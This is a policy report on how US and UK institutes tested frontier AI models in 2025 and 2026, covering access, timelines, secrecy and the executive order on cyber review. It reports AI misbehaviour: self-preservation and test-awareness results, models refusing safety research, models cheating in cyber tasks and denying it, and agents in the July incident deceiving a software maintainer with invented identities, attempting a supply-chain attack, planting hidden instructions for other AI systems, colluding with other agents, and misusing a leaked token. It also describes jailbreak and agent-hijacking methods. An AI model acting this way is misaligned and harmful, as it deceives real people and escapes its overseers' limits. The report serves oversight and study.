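According to OpenAI, early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released product. This test, CAISI's best-documented of 2025, didn't need a helpful-only model.

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in the software. OpenAI wrote that, under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately,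 and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

OpenAI did not say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on. If the attack worked in five out of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 19% to 81%. If it worked in 50 out of 100, the interval would be 40% to 60%. This uncertainty hardly matters for users, because even at a 19% success rate, an attacker who tried it on ten people would have a better than 85% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent.

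A tester with only API access to the model would have missed this attack, because it depended on how the model and the software around it worked together. The attack didn't require the model to have dangerous knowledge or answer a forbidden question. A government that tests only models before release will therefore miss a class of problems that appear once a developer connects a model to a browser and a user's accounts.

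OpenAI's account also suggests that CAISI found the flaws after launch. If so, early access helped the team understand the product but did not keep the flaws from reaching customers. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, an advantage that attackers would soon share.

### Anthropic's classifiers

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), each institute tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

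Anthropic gave testers configurations ranging from completely unprotected models to models with full safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against each added layer of safeguards. It also provided helpful-only variants, which the testers used to score how harmful outputs were and to measure what the model could do. Because Anthropic lists these variants separately, the "completely unprotected" versions may have been ordinary models with the classifiers off, still trained to refuse some requests.

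Anthropic also shared its filters' classifier scores in real time, and gave "trusted" testers documents on the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards, its safeguards reports, and detailed content policies, including specific prohibited requests. Anthropic says this let testers concentrate on the most promising targets instead of searching blindly.

Anthropic gives these examples of what the testers found and what it did in response:

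- Some false claims added to a request fooled early classifiers. Anthropic patched this.
- One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from the filters. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking the single method.
- Encoded or otherwise disguised requests got past the classifiers, and Anthropic improved its detection of them.
- Harmful text broken into innocent-looking pieces also got through, and Anthropic improved its filters.
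- Testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September.

Classifier scores suit this kind of automated search well, because a program can keep every change that lowers the score.

Anthropic doesn't say which institute found which weakness, how many they found, or how long the work took. It does say that testers found weaknesses before and after deployment, so customers must have been using Claude before some of them were fixed.

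Charnock and colleagues rank access to classifier scores one level above access to helpful-only models, so by their scale testers in 2025 had deeper access to the safeguards than to the models behind them. Neither company mentions giving testers log-probabilities, activations or gradients, or turning down a request for them.

The companies' incentives may explain the difference. Finding a hole in a filter helps the company improve it, while finding a dangerous ability a few days before launch may force the company to delay.

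### A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic says it had daily contact with government testers during critical phases of the safeguards work. AISI had far less time with Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI reports in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that it received an early snapshot on 22 September. Fortune (2025) reported on 6 October that the model had been released the previous week, which began on 29 September.

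The testers may have had less time than the week that Charnock and colleagues report, since they also write that AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had "less than a week". The testers had to write up their findings before the release, and Anthropic acknowledged that they had done so "on fairly short notice". There were five business days between 22 September and the weekend before the release week, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 as appropriate for most evaluations.

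AISI presented its results as preliminary. In simulations where the model learns that it will be replaced, the snapshot acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Claude Opus 4.1. But in 16.6% of cases it wrote, without prompting, that it seemed to be in a test, compared with 3.5% and 1.6% for the older models. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised a test is weak evidence of how it will behave with real users.

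Test awareness also complicated Apollo's results. Apollo saw no strategic deception from Sonnet 4.5 on tasks where other models deceived up to 12% of the time. But the snapshot referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases, against 22% for Opus 4.1, and Apollo could not rule out that this explained part of the result.

This question takes time to answer, because testers have to change the scenarios and see whether the behaviour changes with them. UK AISI had only begun to do that. It later went further in *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. AISI built a more realistic simulation of a coding assistant working inside an AI company. The models could not reliably tell the simulated coding sessions from real ones, but they could still recognise many of the scenarios designed to test their alignment.

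None of the three models sabotaged safety research in these tests, although Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. In this exercise AISI could read the Claude models' full chain of thought, but not GPT-5's. The findings on Sonnet 4.5 came after customers had the model.

Before release, Anthropic examined the model's internals for signs that it recognised tests. This was part of what the company believed was the first pre-release white-box audit of a frontier language model. Anthropic does not mention offering AISI or Apollo the same access.

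In Anthropic's defence, it found no significant differences between the snapshots it shared and the released model on the points the testers studied. Testers get more time with safeguards partly because filters carry over from one model to the next. AISI could therefore start testing OpenAI's defences on o3, months before GPT-5 came out. Tests of a finished model can't start until it exists, and every extra week of testing may delay the release by a week. But a company can choose to wait, and Anthropic does not explain why it could not have released Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks later.

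### Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to all free users within days. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google said the model had gone through "pre-release testing" but named no outside tester. The first model card came out 22 days after the release. It did not mention external testing, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. An update on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them.

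On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the company had signed at a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted in 2024. Companies that signed the commitments had promised to disclose whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing their models. Google replied that its models undergo checks by AISI and others, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

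Google told TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release on 25 March, although most readers would take the earlier wording to mean that AISI had tested the model before release.

The remaining disagreement is over what counts as release. In April Tulsee Doshi, who leads product for Gemini, had called the March version "experimental" and said that Google would publish a model card when it launched the production version. By that definition, AISI may still have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Their definition is more sensible, because a dangerous ability does the same harm when the model is labeled "experimental".

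As TIME and Nolan describe them, the commitments required Google to say whether government bodies had taken part in testing, but not to give AISI the model before release. Google said nothing about AISI's part until late August. The charge of secrecy is therefore stronger than the charge of withholding access. No party has said that AISI asked for the model earlier and Google refused.

Less is known about Meta and xAI, although both backed the testing statement at Bletchley. Nolan described the model card for Meta's Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's first for Gemini 2.5 Pro. TIME reported at the end of August that xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. Neither article mentions government access to Llama 4 or Grok 4, so the companies may have refused it, the institutes may never have asked, or testing may have happened in private. Meta publishes the weights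 of its Llama models, so either institute could test Llama 4 after release without asking.

In the table below, a blank cell means that these sources do not give the information.

| Model | Testing body | Access stated | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (OpenAI) | AISI | Safeguard prototypes, helpful-only variants, the monitor's chain of thought, misuse policy, some safeguards and account bans off | May to the releases in July and August | OpenAI |
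| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | CAISI | Early access to the product and to safeguard prototypes, then the released product | | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| Models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Anthropic) | AISI and CAISI | Several classifier versions, unprotected to fully protected configurations, helpful-only variants, classifier scores, internal documents | | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | AISI | Pre-release snapshot | From 22 September, less than a week | Anthropic, Charnock and colleagues |
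| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | AISI | Pre-release snapshot | | UK AISI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | AISI | The model, after its public release on 25 March | | TIME |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | | | | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | | | | |

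## The American testing programme in 2026

xAI, which had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, reached a formal testing agreement with the US government the following spring. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identified these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. That made five companies with agreements covering tests before release, assessments after it, and joint research. NIST did not mention Meta or Amazon, both of which backed the testing statement at Bletchley, but its silence does not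 show that either company turned CAISI down.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the August 2024 agreements. The accounts that companies and institutes published in 2024 and 2025 name only a handful of models, and NIST did not list the rest. The agreements cover testing before and after release, so the total doesn't show how many tests came early enough to affect a launch.

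In 2025, the evidence that CAISI had tested models without their usual safeguards came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, confirmed that developers "frequently" provide such models, but it did not name the companies. Some models are presumably still provided with their safeguards on.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments. If the model runs on a system cleared to hold secrets, American testers, including those from the TRAINS agencies, could ask it the classified questions that British testers promised in 2023 to keep off the companies' systems. NIST did not say where the model would run. It could be on a government computer or on a company server that officials have approved for secret work, and neither arrangement would necessarily give the government a copy of the weights to keep.

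### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks after the announcement, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a separate route for testing models' hacking ability. In April Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft would have made government review mandatory, and a later draft gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump called off the signing in May because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The signed order allows up to 30 days, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) described as a compromise between the administration's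 national security and anti-regulation factions.

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
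2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before attackers get similar tools.

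The order doesn't define access, and the benchmark result could depend on which version of a model testers receive. A model that refuses to attack a network might score below the threshold, while a helpful-only version, which lacks those refusals, might score well above it.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could comply by giving the NSA a single weekend. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The maximum is also shorter than the five to seven weeks implied by AISI's 2024 estimates for a model that raised concerns at every stage. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. If the developer then waits several weeks before releasing it to the public, officials may have longer to test it, though the order does not guarantee this.

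The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. The mandate of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) includes biological and chemical risks, but a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at helping someone make a pathogen would not meet the order's definition. CAISI would have to identify the danger under its own agreements. The order does not mention CAISI and gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so a developer may face two sets of testers for the same model.

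In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service wrote that the order could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

### How voluntary is it?

The text of Section 3 bars its use to justify mandatory licensing or preclearance, but does not limit the government's other powers. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

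None of this proves that any company took part in the reviews under pressure, but a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic that year might decide that volunteering was prudent. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government could use its say in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That may go too far, since a licensing system normally bars companies from selling without a licence, and the order does not.

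### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that companies still faced questions about how the review would work and which models would count. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the framework was complete and on time. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the White House planned to discuss it with industry that day, but the official gave no details of its contents.

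The framework was still confidential five weeks later. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that outsiders did not know what standards companies had to meet or whether they were telling the government about new breakthroughs. Neither side has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. In mid-October Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to AISI, which depends on access to American models.

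OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in early September that his company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". His statement is a developer's claim that a review happened, and it gives no details of how long officials had the model, whether its safeguards were on, or what they found.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The main objection from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order has the NSA's director set the threshold but leaves it to "the Federal Government" to judge individual models, though the NSA is the obvious agency to do both. If the threshold is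 too high, dangerous models skip the review, and if it is too low, testers spend their 30 days on models that don't need it.

The federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and AI experience, and do not depend on developers for funding. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

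Publishing those criteria seems easy to justify, because a list of qualifications would reveal nothing about any model. The proposal for assessors is harder to judge. Research centres that depend on Defense Department contracts would be independent of OpenAI but not of the NSA, which is part of the same department. They could still catch technical errors, which is the federation's main concern, but they would be less likely to challenge a politically convenient decision. Their work would also take up some of the 30 days, a drawback that the federation admits and considers manageable.

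### CAISI loses its director and stops publishing

While the NSA gained a role, CAISI struggled to keep a director. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The replacement resigned after a few months. This was evidently Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as director in the May announcement. By November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director. A company negotiating access that year could have dealt with three different heads of the centre, as well as the new agencies that the order brought in.

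OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies do not usually do this for a body that inspects their products, but CAISI had already helped OpenAI fix flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

CAISI's public reports also stopped. In late November, the latest assessment on NIST's page for the centre was of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt cannot have begun before the second half of that month. CAISI needed no company's cooperation to test GLM-5.2 because anyone can download it. After that report, the public learned nothing from CAISI about the American models it was testing under its agreements.

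In the autumn, officials at the renamed centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, leaving the centre able to run better tests but less free to report unwelcome results. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

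### What access is worth when the findings stay secret

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If they published the benchmark, developers could train on its questions. Questions based on classified knowledge of weapons or intrusions would reveal that knowledge. A report on a new way around a model's safeguards is useful to attackers until the developer fixes the problem. Companies may also share more if they trust the tester not to embarrass them.

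Secret findings can also do a lot of good. CAISI's private report to OpenAI about ChatGPT Agent, for example, made customers safer without their knowledge. The June order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, work that partly depends on confidentiality.

Critics compare this with how the government treats other dangerous products. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points to drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets outsiders check the government's work. The Associated Press cites federal car crash tests, whose data regulators share with the public. The comparison is imperfect because publishing a jailbreak helps people use it, a risk that crash test data doesn't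 carry.

But the critics are right that secrecy hides bad testing as well as dangerous knowledge. If officials report only that they reviewed a model, outsiders cannot tell whether they ran a test ten times or 300, whether the model refused most of the questions, or whether officials kept a finding secret for security reasons or political ones.

There is some reason to worry that politics may affect what the government publishes about its tests. In a NIST red-teaming exercise in October 2024, around 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the completed report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the report told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing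 such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. The accounts are anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive is unproven.

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions, attack methods and unpatched flaws. It is much weaker for the name of the model, the number of days officials had it, the kind of access they received, and whether the developer fixed what they found. Officials could publish those details after a model's release without helping attackers much. Some of the details might embarrass a company and make it less willing to give testers access, so the government would have to decide how much access it was willing to risk.

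### The tests nobody had to permit

In spring 2026, staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users and tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the companies' knowledge or consent. The resulting report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, is dated 16 October and came out on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the work.

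GAO chose the four platforms for their popularity and randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, the consumer models of that spring. All four platforms resisted at first, but investigators got past the safeguards on each and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours. Outside experts then checked the plans, and GAO judged them largely viable.

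FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported only one test per platform. One success in one attempt is enough to show that the safeguards could fail, but it gives little information about how often they fail. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Treating all four tests as repeats of the same experiment would raise that lower bound to 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05, but the models and scenarios differed. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not rank the platforms.

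GAO's tests also couldn't show how much the chatbots added. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots gave any advantage over ordinary internet searches, and GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. The investigators had used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate their contributions from ChatGPT's. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) also mentions errors in the chatbots' output, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event.

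By the time the report came out, the companies had newer models. OpenAI told reporters that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI also took the requests behind 325 of the responses, reran them on GPT-6 Astra, and said that the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. This evidence is limited because OpenAI ran the test itself and used requests that investigators had worked out against the old model. Someone attacking the new one would change the requests until something worked.

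The exercise did test account bans, a safeguard that AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent had left out. GAO's investigators faced whatever monitoring the four companies applied to their customers, paying or not. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether that was a safety measure or a fault.

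GAO could do all this because it used the public product, the most limited form of access. The companies had no chance to prepare and no say over publication. But GAO could not test a model before customers had it, turn off safeguards one layer at a time to see which had failed, or learn what the models could do without safeguards. CAISI can do those things, but only with a developer's consent, and the public may never hear the results.

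GAO also showed that a government body can publish a finding without its dangerous parts, by withholding its prompts and not revealing which chatbot had produced which plan. Kevin Walsh, who led the work, said there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the finding at all, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, promised an early hearing on AI risks. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill before Congress that would require evaluation of certain models before release.

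### Self-policing and embedded evaluators

For now the administration prefers to leave much of the checking to the companies. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and as of a November AP report his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Earlier in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

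Evaluators who work inside a company could end up knowing more about its models than CAISI does, especially if they can examine a model's internals. But the company can limit their access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role such evaluators leave for government testing. One possible role is comparing a model's abilities with classified knowledge of what attackers are trying to do, which most private evaluators can't do. Companies also can't choose a friendlier government, as they can an auditor. But they can decline government testing, because neither the accord nor the pledges oblige them to give a model to CAISI or the NSA.

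## British tests with safeguards removed in 2026, and what went wrong

AISI depends on the companies' consent as much as CAISI does, but in 2026 it told the public far more. It published results for models with their developers' filters switched off, and in August it described how two of those models had targeted real people and services during a test.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI tested it before deployment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, known as capture-the-flag, the model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

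The harder kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over. AISI's range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office IT that comes before the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about what it could do to a power plant.

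AISI did not state in April whether the model's safeguards were on. In its August report on a later test, it said that switching off the developers' cyber classifiers was standard in its cyber testing, so they were probably off in April too. AISI doesn't mention a helpful-only version in either account, so it most likely had the ordinary model, with its refusal training intact and the classifiers removed.

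In May AISI reported that it had received a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that the later version was more able, because each version had only ten attempts. If the two were equally able, luck would produce a gap that wide about one time in four. The Cooling Tower result strengthens AISI's case, because the April version never finished that range. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimate of what the best models can do. If AISI had received one snapshot before the announcement and nothing afterwards, its published figures would have been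 out of date within weeks, and nobody outside Anthropic would have known.

### What a token budget does to the answer

AISI also limits how long a model can work on a task by capping the number of tokens, or units of text, it processes. The limit is 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's standard suite of short cyber tasks and up to 100 million on the ranges.

AISI uses the short tasks to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

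AISI acknowledges that its low token limit understates what models can do. It keeps the limit because a constant budget makes old and new models comparable, and because without one the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and when AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. OpenAI had not given AISI any new form of access between the two results.

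Models were also still completing more steps on the ranges as they approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects they would have gone further with more. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 came at one token budget, so someone using a larger one should expect to do better.

The effect has grown with newer models. In a test AISI published on 1 December, a typical run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 2.5 million would have ended that run about 3% of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a failure for a model that succeeded every time.

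Time is a bigger obstacle to larger budgets than money. GPT-6 Astra's median run in that test took 42.6 hours, so twelve runs of that length would take about three weeks if AISI had to do them one after another. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so a dozen runs of the more expensive model would cost about $5,000.

### The runs of 25 to 28 July

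On 21 July AISI reported that every model in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gave the rates as 12.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating.

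Four days later AISI began a routine exercise to compare one of its existing ranges with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked inside virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. But AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

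According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were instructed to act as security experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff found that an agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to get into the range by submitting malicious code to a real open-source project, which anyone can use and propose changes to. This was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that the target relies on instead of attacking the target directly.

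A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and posed as them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

The agent also sent messages and files to real people through an online file-transfer service, trying to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code. It planted hidden instructions where it reasoned other automated systems might read and follow them. It left public messages on GitHub, which hosts the project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these.

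OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used a GitHub access token, left in public view by another developer's agent, to look for a way into the range. Sol also registered accounts with outside network services and exposed a server holding attack code to the public internet. The attack didn't work, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. These rates are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The usual statistics also assume that runs are independent, which these were not once agents could leave each other accounts and instructions.

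AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said some actions had a limited effect on the outside world in contained circumstances. It credited people who had no part in the test with preventing worse, including the maintainer and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. In several cases, AISI wrote, "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

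### Why the agents did it

None of the agents broke out of its sandbox, because AISI had given them access outside it. AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's main explanation is that the agent was working to complete the task and kept trying approaches until it reached some that involved deceiving people.

AISI also made mistakes that pushed the agents in that direction. In a number of runs, it misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the rules.

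The missing instruction is harder to judge. AISI noted in its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system) is a recognised hacking technique. A model told to behave like a skilled attacker could take it as part of the job. AISI said that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, but that the need for them had not been obvious with alignment-trained models. This is a weak excuse, because AISI had reported cheating by every model it tested in the same month.

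The maintainer had to deal with the fake identities, but nobody knows whether the agent understood that the people were real. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a passage from the technical report in which AISI was unsure how far the model had realised this. Schneier on Security noted that at one point the models seemed to recognise that they were dealing with the real GitHub. The test setup is mostly to blame if the agent thought it was playing a hacker in a simulation. If it knew the people were real, the problem is in the model, and tighter restrictions on the test would hide that problem without fixing it.

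### A more dangerous model in the tester's hands

AISI defended these conditions as the way to measure the most the models could do. Testing without filters also reflects a real risk, because determined attackers can sometimes get past them. In February, AISI had introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

But the developer's classifiers that keep testers from seeing what a model can do also keep the model from using those capabilities against people. When AISI switched them off, it had few safeguards of its own to prevent such harm. It did not monitor the evaluation as it ran, and its general security monitoring caught the traffic only afterwards. The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July and was detected because of Tor traffic. An agent that had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

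AISI wrote that it exists to uncover precisely this kind of behaviour, and there is some truth in that. No company had published anything quite like it, and AISI said it had never before seen these risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But AISI learned that Mythos 5 would deceive a software maintainer only because of an accident while it was comparing two ranges, and the people put at risk had never agreed to be in a test. Two months later, AISI published a study of the same behaviour in simulation, where no real person could be deceived.

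AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. All its other evaluations already used fine-grained limits on network traffic. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, and the British government did not make its staff available to comment.

### What stopped, and what started again

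Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped the runs, isolated the machines and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then told GitHub, which confirmed that the activity had broken its terms of service. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI said it planned to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

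AISI promised lasting changes. It would build fine-grained network controls into its ranges and require staff to justify internet access each time, instead of granting it by default. It would monitor evaluations as they ran and be able to block out-of-scope actions. It would also check that its tasks were solvable by the intended route, and it was searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes, including the work that remained.

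The developers heard about the incident only after AISI had contained it. OpenAI says that AISI told it on 3 August, six days after the alert. OpenAI had some claim to know sooner, since it had allowed AISI to run Sol without classifiers. It said it wanted clearer rules for notifying companies of incidents, and that it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

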